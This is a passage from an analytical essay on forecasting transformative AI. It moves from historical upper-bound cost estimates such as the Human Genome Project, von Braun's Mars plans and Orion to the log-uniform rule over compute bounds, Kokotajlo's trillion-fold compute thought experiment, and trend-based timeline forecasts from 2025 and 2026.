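Bohr judged the size of the effort better than Frisch and Peierls did, but he was wrong that it made a bomb impossible. The Manhattan Project cost two billion dollars, less than 1% of what the American economy produced in 1945. A government at war would pay that for a weapon its enemy might build first.

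The low estimate still led officials to investigate an idea that Bohr had thought hopeless. By the time the true cost became clear, they wanted the bomb enough to pay it.

### The plan for the human genome

The National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988) estimated what it would take to read all 3 billion letters, or nucleotides, of the human genome with existing methods. A skilled worker could sequence up to about 100,000 nucleotides a year and cost a laboratory about $100,000. The whole genome would therefore take

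3 × 10⁹ / 10⁵ = 30,000 person-years,

and cost $3 billion. That was the optimistic end, because some laboratories managed only half that speed and no one had yet sustained the higher rate. The committee also wanted the genomes of other species for comparison, which would double the amount of sequencing.

The committee advised against starting at that price. It proposed spending $200 million a year for 15 years, also $3 billion in total, and using much of the early money to improve the technology. In its scenario, the same money would pay for five times as much mapping and sequencing in each five-year period as in the one before. That meant a 25-fold improvement overall, which the committee called ambitious. The target for 2000 was to sequence a billion nucleotides a year.

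The plan depended on this improvement. It provided for about 1,200 people in the early years, who would have needed 25 years to sequence the human genome at 1987 rates even if they had done nothing else. When others first proposed the project, the biologist David Baltimore had estimated that it would take 100 years. According to *Notes from a Revolution*, in Issues in Science and Technology, this would have been about right if the technology of 1985 had not improved.

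The table compares the plan with the outcome, using *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) and a later cost summary, both from NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute.

| | 1988 plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US spending | $3 billion | $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars |
| Duration | 15 years | 13 years, ending in April 2003 |
| Cost per nucleotide | 4 to 8 cents after a 25-fold improvement | Under 2 cents for a second genome in 2003 |
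| Errors | At most 1 in 1,000 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |

The close match in total spending is less impressive than it looks, because Congress set the budget each year and an agency usually spends what it receives. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget* shows that annual funding did not pass $200 million until 1995, then rose to $437 million by 2003. Most of the money went to other work, such as sequencing flies and mice and developing new instruments. The committee's real success was in predicting how much science the money would buy.

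NHGRI estimates that the sequencing itself cost between $500 million and $1 billion, so the margin against the $3 billion for existing methods was a factor of 3 to 6. A second genome in 2003 would have cost about $50 million, so most of the savings came too late for the first. The first sequence was also slightly incomplete, with fewer than 400 gaps in regions that nobody could reliably read. Researchers did not publish a complete sequence until 2022.

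Even with a good plan, the Human Genome Project nearly failed to win support. In 1990 the biochemist Martin Rechsteiner urged researchers across the country to oppose it as "a waste of national resources", and many feared it would take money from their own grants. It went ahead because two federal agencies and several senators wanted it, and because its budget of $200 million a year was only about 3% of government spending on biological research.

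### Von Braun's fleet and its successors

The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun planned an expedition to Mars before anyone had put a satellite into orbit. His book *The Mars Project*, published in German in 1952, described sending 70 people in ten ships weighing 4,000 tons each. Reusable rockets would make 950 flights to carry the parts and fuel into orbit, 40 tons at a time. The flights would burn 5.3 million tons of propellant, which von Braun priced at $500 million.

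That price covered only the propellant. Each launch would have used about twice as much propellant as the Saturn V, the rocket that later took astronauts to the Moon and that NASA launched only 13 times. The plan would also have failed at the landing. Von Braun wanted to use winged gliders, but in 1965 the Mariner 4 probe found that the Martian atmosphere was much thinner than he had assumed.

Later designers needed far less, as the table shows. It includes the 1968 Boeing design described in *Humans to Mars*, a history of Mars planning.

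| Plan | Ships | Crew | Tons leaving Earth orbit | Tons per person | Cargo launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Braun, 1952 | 10 | 70 | 40,000 | 570 | 950 |
| Von Braun and Ley, 1956 | 2 | 12 | 3,740 | 310 | 400 |
| Boeing, 1968 | 1 | 6 | 1,000–2,000 | 170–330 | 6 |
| NASA task force, 1989 | 1 | 5 | About 700 | 140 | 5 |
| Energia (Soviet Union), 1991 | 1 | 4 | 355 | 90 | 5 |

The weight fell more than a hundredfold in four decades. Better engineering cut the weight per person about sixfold, and the rest of the reduction came from sending fewer people.

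Von Braun did not treat his plan as a forecast. In 1954 he wrote that people would certainly go to Mars but would not be ready for "a century or more".

### Missing money or missing demand?

Lack of money is a good explanation for why nobody built von Braun's first fleet, but a weaker one for why nobody carried out the later plans. Boeing estimated that its whole program would cost $29 billion. The United States could have afforded that, since it was not much more than the roughly $25 billion the country spent on the Apollo Moon landings.

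But few people in government wanted to pay that much for a crewed Mars mission. According to *Humans to Mars*, Congress cut all money for advanced planning and a robotic Mars mission from NASA's budget in 1967, because it saw both as first steps toward an expensive crewed program. The Vietnam War was taking a growing share of the federal budget, and neither Congress nor the White House supported another project on the scale of Apollo. Apollo had been a race against the Soviet Union, and there was no comparable reason to go to Mars.

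President George H. W. Bush tried again in 1989. NASA internally estimated that a Moon base and a first Mars expedition would cost $258 billion, more than half of it a reserve for overruns and changes. Congress refused to fund the initiative. "Basically, we don't have the money," said Robert Traxler, who chaired the House subcommittee that handled NASA's budget. The program would have cost about $15 billion a year on average, a little over 1% of federal spending at the time. The government could have afforded that, but it was running a large deficit and Congress had other priorities.

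### Orion and the test ban

Orion was a design for a spaceship that would drop atomic bombs behind it and be pushed forward by the explosions. A thick plate at the back would take the force of each blast, and shock absorbers would soften the jolt. Make's *Project Orion* (2007) describes the physicist Ted Taylor's 1958 proposal for a 4,000-ton vehicle carrying 2,600 bombs of five kilotons each. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, gave the project just under $1 million to start.

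The team built small models that used ordinary explosives. Two broke up in flight, but in 1959 a third rose to 100 feet and landed safely by parachute, according to the San Diego Reader. Freeman Dyson, one of the project's leading physicists, hoped to reach Mars by 1965 and Saturn by 1970. The 1959 flight showed that a series of explosions could lift a craft, but not that a full-sized plate would survive thousands of nuclear blasts.

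The usual explanation for Orion's end is a treaty between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain that banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. After it came into force in October 1963, a test flight would have been illegal however much money the project had. Dyson testified in favor of the treaty, which he said "meant death to Orion", according to Retro Report.

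But demand was weak even before the ban. NASA turned Orion down in February 1960, and the Air Force took over the project without a clear use for it. Discover's *The Grandest Rocket Ever* reports that the team invented military missions to win the Air Force's support, including a fleet of Orions armed with nuclear warheads. The project was also secret, so it could not build public support. The treaty made Orion illegal, but it probably would not have flown by 1970 anyway.

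The ban also reflected a harm that the project's budget left out. Each launch from the ground would have spread radioactive fallout over people who had no say. An upper bound usually includes only the builder's costs, but governments may prohibit a project because it would harm others.

### Drexler's exploratory engineering

The engineer Eric Drexler tried to show what was possible without predicting when it would happen. He called this exploratory engineering. In *Nanosystems* (1992) he applied it to molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build products by guiding reactive molecules into place. He estimated that a one-kilogram system could make about its own weight in products every hour.

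Unlike most engineers, Drexler designed things that nobody could make yet, so he could not test them by building them. He compensated with wide safety margins. He used stiff, diamond-like parts whose behavior was relatively easy to calculate, and accepted designs that performed much worse than the best possible ones. If a simple, wasteful design would work, the limits of technology must be at least as high as that design's performance.

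For example, heat makes everything vibrate, which could cause a molecular arm to put a molecule in the wrong place. The typical error is

√(kT / s),

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and s is the stiffness of the arm. At room temperature, a stiffness of 25 newtons per meter, roughly what Drexler proposed, gives an error of 0.013 nanometers. Neighboring carbon atoms in diamond are 0.15 nanometers apart, so the arm would almost never reach the wrong one. Even if the arm were only a quarter as stiff, the error would merely double.

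Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that such machines could never work. He wrote that controlling a reaction means controlling all the atoms around it, and that there isn't room for that many mechanical fingers. The fingers would also stick to the atoms they were supposed to release. He called these the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring whole molecules together in the right position, where they would react through ordinary chemical forces. He pointed to the ribosome, which builds proteins in every living cell without fingers. Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon crystals, and he asked what would take their place in a dry machine.

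Drexler was right that the finger argument did not apply to his design. But the ribosome is an existence proof for only one kind of molecular machine, and Smalley asked a good question about the chemistry. Drexler had calculated in detail how finished machines might behave, but he said much less about how to build the first one. The US National Academies reviewed the idea in 2006 and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what range of reactions, error rates or speeds such systems would achieve.

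By December 2026 nobody had built a factory of the kind Drexler described. Researchers can use the tip of a microscope to move single atoms and make or break chosen bonds, but only slowly and on a few kinds of surface. They have made much more progress in designing proteins, which Drexler suggested in 1981 as a first step. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for that work.

Molecular manufacturing therefore differs from the Mars plans, for which Boeing could state a price that Congress could decide not to pay. Nobody can say what Drexler's factory would cost, because nobody knows all the steps needed to build it from today's tools. His designs may show that such a factory is possible, but they do not put an upper bound on the effort needed to build one.

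### When a price gives a date

Forecasters usually compare the cost of a project with what the largest possible buyer could afford. The histories of the bomb and the Mars plans suggest comparing it with what a buyer would choose to spend. That amount can rise suddenly, as it did during the Second World War, but it can also fall. As the estimated cost of going to Mars fell, so did the chance that anyone would pay for it. American spending on the nuclear rockets that Boeing's ship needed dropped from a peak of $181 million in 1964 to $140 million by 1967.

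A legal ban can stop a project whatever its cost. The nuclear test ban stopped Orion, and some proposals to slow AI would restrict training runs that companies are eager to pay for. An upper bound on cost gives a date only if someone is willing to pay that much and is legally allowed to.

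## How much a bound should move AI timelines

The cost of a construction gives only a latest date, even when someone is willing and allowed to pay for it. A forecaster still has to decide how likely each earlier date is. Knowing the margin would settle this, but nobody knows it in advance, and margins in games and code-breaking have ranged from about 1 to more than 10¹⁸.

### The log-uniform rule

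A commenter on Karnofsky's reply to Yudkowsky started by assuming that 10⁴³ FLOP would be enough for transformative AI and that 10²³ would not. The commenter's first guess was a 50% chance that 10³³ would be enough, because 33 is halfway between 23 and 43. This log-uniform rule spreads the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between what has failed and what should suffice. Spreading it evenly over the number of operations would make much less sense, because 90% of the probability would then lie above 10⁴² FLOP.

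The commenter considered this a good first guess for any unknown number when one knows only a lower and an upper limit. Someone who knows more should adjust it.

Another reader objected that the difficulty of repeating evolution has nothing to do with neural networks, because larger networks might stop improving before they reach general intelligence. By analogy, the reader asked, if a fuel with Y times today's energy density would make interstellar travel possible, is there really a 50% chance that √Y times would be enough?

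The commenter replied that the running time of one algorithm often helps predict the running time of a very different one, and that reductions like the one from 10⁴⁰ to 10³⁰ operations seem routine. The commenter was relying mostly on experience with traditional algorithms, such as those for networks of roads or cables, and had much less evidence about machine learning.

Such large improvements are not routine. Factoring improved by even more, but trying keys remained the practical attack on DES, and Deep Blue won at chess with about as much computation as its designers had estimated. The rule is still reasonable, because it doesn't require the more efficient method to resemble evolution. If 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough, the true requirement lies somewhere below that, and a forecaster without further evidence has little reason to favor one part of the range. Someone who expects neural networks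 to succeed soon or not at all does have a reason, and should put more of the probability near the two ends.

The commenter made an exception for astronomically large bounds. If 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ operations would be enough and 2 to the power of 2¹⁰ would not, the rule gives a median of about 2 to the power of 2⁹⁹, but the commenter would have guessed closer to 2 to the power of 2⁵⁰. Blind search for a program as long as the human genome has a bound of this kind, a number with 1.8 billion digits. The ordinary rule gives a median of about 10 to the power of 900 million, and the commenter's adjustment lowers this to about 10 to the power of 220,000. Neither figure is useful for forecasting, so the rule needs a much tighter bound.

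### A worked example

The lower limit should be the largest training run that has not produced transformative AI. The largest known run is still Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If compute had kept growing 3.6-fold a year, the largest run of late 2026 would be around 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but many leading models have used far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ FLOP each. Some of these were ahead of all earlier models. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov guesses that a larger model, which Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

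Cotra estimates that repeating evolution would take about 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is 14 orders of magnitude above a lower limit of 10²⁷. Spreading the probability evenly gives each order of magnitude 1/14, or about 7%. A lower limit of 10²⁶ would give each one 6.7%, so a tenfold error in the lower limit hardly matters.

The forecaster should repeat the calculation as larger runs fail. If a run of 10²⁸ FLOP also did not produce transformative AI, 13 orders of magnitude would remain, each with a 7.7% probability. In 2020, when GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP was the lower limit, the rule would have given each of the 18 remaining orders of magnitude a 5.6% probability. Developers have since increased training compute by four orders of magnitude, so the rule implied a 22% chance of transformative AI by now, and its absence is only weak evidence against the rule.

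The dates depend on how fast the largest runs grow, and estimates differ. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the 3.6-fold in the figures that Alexander used. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, 3.6-fold growth would fall to about 2.4-fold, close to the growth in new AI computing capacity, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put at 2.5-fold a year.

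| Yearly growth | What grows | Chance per year | Years to a 50% chance | Years to 10⁴¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7-fold | Compute and algorithms | 7.4% | 7 | 14 |
| 5-fold | Compute | 5.0% | 10 | 20 |
| 3.6-fold | Compute | 4.0% | 13 | 25 |
| 2.4-fold | Compute, without longer runs | 2.7% | 18 | 37 |

The last column is unrealistic because nobody could pay for that much growth. If the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, it will fall about a thousandfold in 25 years. A run 10¹⁴ times as large as today's would then cost 10¹¹ times as much. At the price Cotra projected for 2025, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP costs $2.5 billion, so the larger run would cost more than a million times what the world now produces in a year.

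Suppose instead that compute grows 3.6-fold a year until 2030, and spending then stays flat while compute prices keep falling. The largest run in 2050 would use about 4 × 10³¹ FLOP, and the rule would give a 33% chance of transformative AI by then. The evolution bound doesn't set a latest date in this century unless prices fall much faster.

### Counting better algorithms twice

The 10.7-fold rate includes gains from better algorithms. Those gains are real, but a forecaster who applies the log-uniform rule to the evolution bound has already allowed for them. The 14 orders of magnitude cover every method that people might discover, including many that nobody has thought of yet. If the best of these methods needs 10³⁴ FLOP, discovering it would be a ten-million-fold improvement on repeating evolution. A forecaster who then assumes that better algorithms will reduce the 10³⁴ further has counted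 the same discovery twice.

The mistake is clearest at the upper limit. A literal repeat of evolution would take 10⁴¹ FLOP even if researchers learn to train a language model with a third as much compute each year, because that does not change how many operations all past nervous systems performed. Only growth in physical compute would bring the repeat closer, so the 14 years in the table's first row are wrong even if every trend continues.

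The forecaster can avoid this by spreading the probability over all discoverable methods and counting only physical compute. The resulting dates may be too early, since someone has to find a method before anyone can use it. Cotra avoided the problem by starting from the methods of 2020 instead of all discoverable ones, so effective compute was the right measure for her forecast.

The pace of discovery could also change suddenly. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess that effective compute would grow by six orders of magnitude in the first year after AI fully automates AI research at a company, if the company went as fast as possible. The same growth would take about six years at the recent rate. Forecasts that convert orders of magnitude to years by assuming steady growth would then be wrong.

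### Allowing for failure

In the example so far, 10⁴¹ FLOP is certain to be enough. A forecaster who doubts this should assign some probability to the case where it isn't. The table shows the effect if no smaller amount would work in that case.

| Chance that 10⁴¹ FLOP is not enough | Chance for each order of magnitude | Chance that 10³⁰ FLOP is enough | Median requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.1% | 21% | 10³⁴ |
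| 10% | 6.4% | 19% | 6 × 10³⁴ |
| 20% | 5.7% | 17% | 6 × 10³⁵ |
| 50% | 3.6% | 11% | 10⁴¹ |

Cotra's 90% confidence corresponds to the second row. Doubt about the bound shifts the median a lot but has less effect on the probability assigned to the next few orders of magnitude.

Even this treatment is too pessimistic. If a rerun of evolution failed because Earth had been unusually lucky, some other method might still work with far less compute. For that case, the forecaster could use a higher limit, the 10⁴⁷ FLOP needed to simulate a million Earths. That is 20 orders of magnitude above today's runs, so each order of magnitude gets 5%. With a 20% chance that this higher limit is the right one, the next order of magnitude gets 6.7%, barely less than the original 7.1%.

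### A trillion times more compute

The log-uniform rule uses only the two limits. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, tried to judge the middle of the range directly. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), he imagines that computers became a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. ("OOM" stands for order of magnitude.) Projects that used 10²³ FLOP in reality, such as AlphaStar and GPT-3, could then have used 10³⁵. He describes five things developers might have built.

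| Design | What it would be |
|---|---|
| OmegaStar | A brain-sized version of AlphaStar that learns 30,000 video games and also learns to predict text, images and video |
| Amp(GPT-7) | A language model with 10¹⁷ parameters, whose copies split large tasks among themselves, with the best-performing teams selected over 50,000 generations |
| Crystal Nights | A rerun of evolution in a planet-sized virtual world |
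| Skunkworks | Automated engineering that tries 1,000 variations of a design for 1,000 generations, in more detailed simulations that use a million times as much compute |
| Neuromorph | A simulated brain based on a rough scan, with plausible guesses for the missing details |

Crystal Nights would have to be a million times more efficient than nature to fit the compute budget. Kokotajlo would start it with large-brained land animals, remove the energy demands of a big brain, and reward the animals with food for solving puzzles. For Neuromorph, he allowed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or roughly 10²⁵ FLOP for a simulated year. The budget would cover 100,000 generations of 100,000 such brains, each simulated for a year.

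He then asked how likely it was that transformative AI would have appeared by the end of 2020 in this imaginary world, which amounts to asking whether 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough with 2020 methods. Kokotajlo answered 90%, and said he would have answered 99% if he had not allowed for unknown problems and other people's disagreement. Cotra's distribution implied about 50%.

The difference greatly affects the forecast date. Suppose someone answers 80% and multiplies all of Cotra's probabilities below 10³⁵ FLOP by 1.6 to match. Her model reached a 30% chance of transformative AI soon after 2040, and that chance becomes 48%. The median therefore moves from about 2050 to about 2040, even though her growth rates stay the same.

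### Would the five designs work?

One reviewer praised the exercise for starting from the compute and asking what people could build with it. A forecaster who instead estimates what a single imagined technology would require may miss a better use of the same resources. One criticism, however, was that figures such as 50,000 generations sound impressive but don't show what abilities would result.

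Kokotajlo later gave reasons why his answer might be too high. He thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that language models would stop improving before developers had scaled them up by six orders of magnitude. Such a plateau would probably rule out Amp(GPT-7) and perhaps OmegaStar. Developers have since scaled models by more than six orders of magnitude in effective compute, and the models have kept improving. Much of that increase came from better algorithms, however, and the largest training runs use only about 10,000 times as much physical compute as GPT-3's. Nobody has tested what 2020 methods would do with a trillion times GPT-3's compute.

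Another problem is that Amp(GPT-7) would train on 10¹⁷ pieces of data, over 300 times the estimated stock of public human text. Kokotajlo planned to include the world's audio and video, but his thought experiment assumed only more computation, not more data.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah raised the best objection to Neuromorph. He argued that if the method worked, someone should already have used it on the worm *C. elegans*. Simulating its 302 neurons for a day, for 100 generations of 100 worms, would take only 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and cost about $3. Kokotajlo replied in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron than people. A worm's genes could specify each of its neurons separately, whereas the human genome is far too small for that and must rely on general rules. Shah answered that even if worms were a hundred times harder, the cost would rise only to $300.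 His doubt looks justified, since biologists still lack a complete model of the worm's behavior. But Kokotajlo had already called Neuromorph the least likely of his designs to succeed.

Another commenter pointed out that a skeptic could accept every design and still expect AI to need nearly 10³⁵ FLOP, since Kokotajlo had designed each project to use a budget of about that size. The reply was that ruling out larger requirements should raise the probability of all the smaller ones in proportion. That is correct but doesn't help much if the skeptic already gave the smaller amounts very little probability. An answer to Kokotajlo's question gives the total probability below 10³⁵ FLOP, but the forecaster still needs something like the log-uniform rule to distribute it among the smaller amounts.

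Suppose that in 2020 someone had spread Kokotajlo's 90% evenly over the 12 orders of magnitude from 10²³ to 10³⁵ FLOP, giving each 7.5%. If the largest run now uses 10²⁷ FLOP, equivalent to about 10³⁰ in 2020 terms, then seven orders of magnitude have passed without transformative AI, ruling out 52.5 percentage points of the original probability. Of the 47.5 points that remain, 37.5 lie below 10³⁵. The chance that 10³⁵ is enough has therefore fallen from 90% to 79%, but the probability for each remaining order of magnitude has risen from 7.5% to 16%.

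The 10.7-fold rate is appropriate here because the question is about 2020 methods. Effective compute would grow by about one order of magnitude a year and reach 10³⁵ in late 2031. This forecaster should therefore expect roughly a 16% chance of transformative AI in each of the next five years, more than twice the highest figure from the evolution bound.

### From affordable to built

AI companies can already afford much larger training runs than they carry out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. At the price Cotra projected for 2025, $50 billion would buy 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 20 times the lower limit in the example. Under the log-uniform rule, a run of that size would have about a 9% chance of being enough. But OpenAI also needs compute for its customers and for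 research, and Epoch estimated that most of its research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

Companies may also agree to wait. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that they adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. As Kaplan describes the plan, each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a particular milestone. Kaplan offered to collaborate on shared measures but argued that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for a slower pace. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their compute.

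If companies kept to limits like these, the date of transformative AI would depend on progress in safety research as well as on compute. A forecast based only on when developers could afford the compute would be too early by however long it took to reach the milestones. The proposals would have little effect if an important developer refused to join.

A limit on training compute might not slow progress much. In the shortform post, backslashN argues that McCandlish's figure is bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because unmonitored projects may soon have enough compute for dangerous models. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. A METR staff member quoted by thezvi prefers loss to compute as a measure because much of the recent acceleration in AI research appears to come from using compute more efficiently.

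### From built to transformative

A model could be capable enough to transform the economy years before it does so. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organizations will limit how fast society changes. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks.

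Kapoor and his colleagues ask whether such delays could be shortened, perhaps by doing more drug testing in simulations. They are also less sure than many forecasters that AI can already do the difficult parts of research. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the AI agents' papers, even though the same kinds of agents have made rapid progress on tasks with easily checked answers.

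Whether a forecast should include time for adoption depends on what the forecaster means by transformative AI. Karnofsky's more detailed test includes AI that could do most of the world's work at about the cost of employing people, and a model could pass it before most employers had adopted it. To forecast when the world will change, a forecaster has to add the time adoption takes. If adoption takes ten years, every date from the log-uniform rule moves ten years later. The delay could be much shorter for AI research, because an AI company can use a new model as soon as it has been trained, without waiting for customers or regulators.

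### Forecasts from measured trends

The main forecasts of 2025 and 2026 still use effective compute, but they no longer rely on the brain to estimate how much compute AI needs. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) considers the record of brain-based forecasts surprisingly good. Along with Moravec and Kurzweil, it mentions Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who since 2001 has given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. But by 2025 the group thought performance on tests was better evidence. Its model extrapolated METR's measurements of how long a software task AI can complete to the point where AI could replace all of a company's programmers.

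Forecasts based on measured trends are also uncertain. Nobody knows what length of task an AI must be able to complete to replace every programmer. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of task length will be easier than the last, and one critic noted that changing this assumption could move one model's forecast from 2028 to 2049.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that in August 2026 AI made them twice as fast as they would be without it. He expected the gain, meaning the speed multiple minus 1, to double every five months, and thought AI could replace all the programmers once it made them 20 times as fast. The gain would then have risen from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts that point in May 2028.

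The three forecasters combined this with the older method and with a projection of AI companies' revenue. The table shows when each expected AI to be able to replace a leading company's programmers, assuming development went as fast as technically possible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
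| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. They calculated that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that much speedup by November. All of them now expect that in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably be able to replace all the human researchers at an AI company. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

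These dates rely heavily on one estimate of the speedup, which METR itself thought could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold for total progress. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) gave a date about five years later. Its main uncertainties were how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks that AI can automate. But recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

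### When a bound stops adding information

A distant bound adds little to a forecast once measured trends point to a much earlier date. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that recent trends will continue and produce transformative AI by the end of 2030. For the other 30%, they use the log-uniform rule, with compute growing 3.6-fold a year until 2030 and only prices improving after that. The table shows how the forecast changes with the upper limit and with the forecaster's confidence in the trends.

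| Chance that trends continue | Upper limit (FLOP) | Chance by end of 2030 | Chance by end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10⁴¹ | 75% | 80% |
| 70% | 10⁴⁷ | 73% | 77% |
| 50% | 10⁴¹ | 58% | 67% |

Raising the upper limit a millionfold changes the forecast by at most three percentage points, while becoming less confident in the trends changes it by 13 to 17. The forecaster would therefore learn more about the next few years by better measuring how much AI speeds up research than by refining the upper limit with a better estimate of how many worms have ever lived.

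Bounds remain more useful for later dates, where measured trends are less reliable. The AI Futures Project suggests the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it has lasted so far, and would not confidently extrapolate its test results for thirty years. In August its forecasters' medians differed by only about two years, but the dates by which they were 90% confident ranged from 2030 to 2070. A bound could help narrow that range if it were tight enough for developers to reach within a few decades. Cotra's medium-horizon anchor would qualify, if sound, because it is only about four and a half orders of magnitude above today's effective compute. Even if growth in effective compute slowed to a doubling each year, developers would reach the anchor in about 2041.
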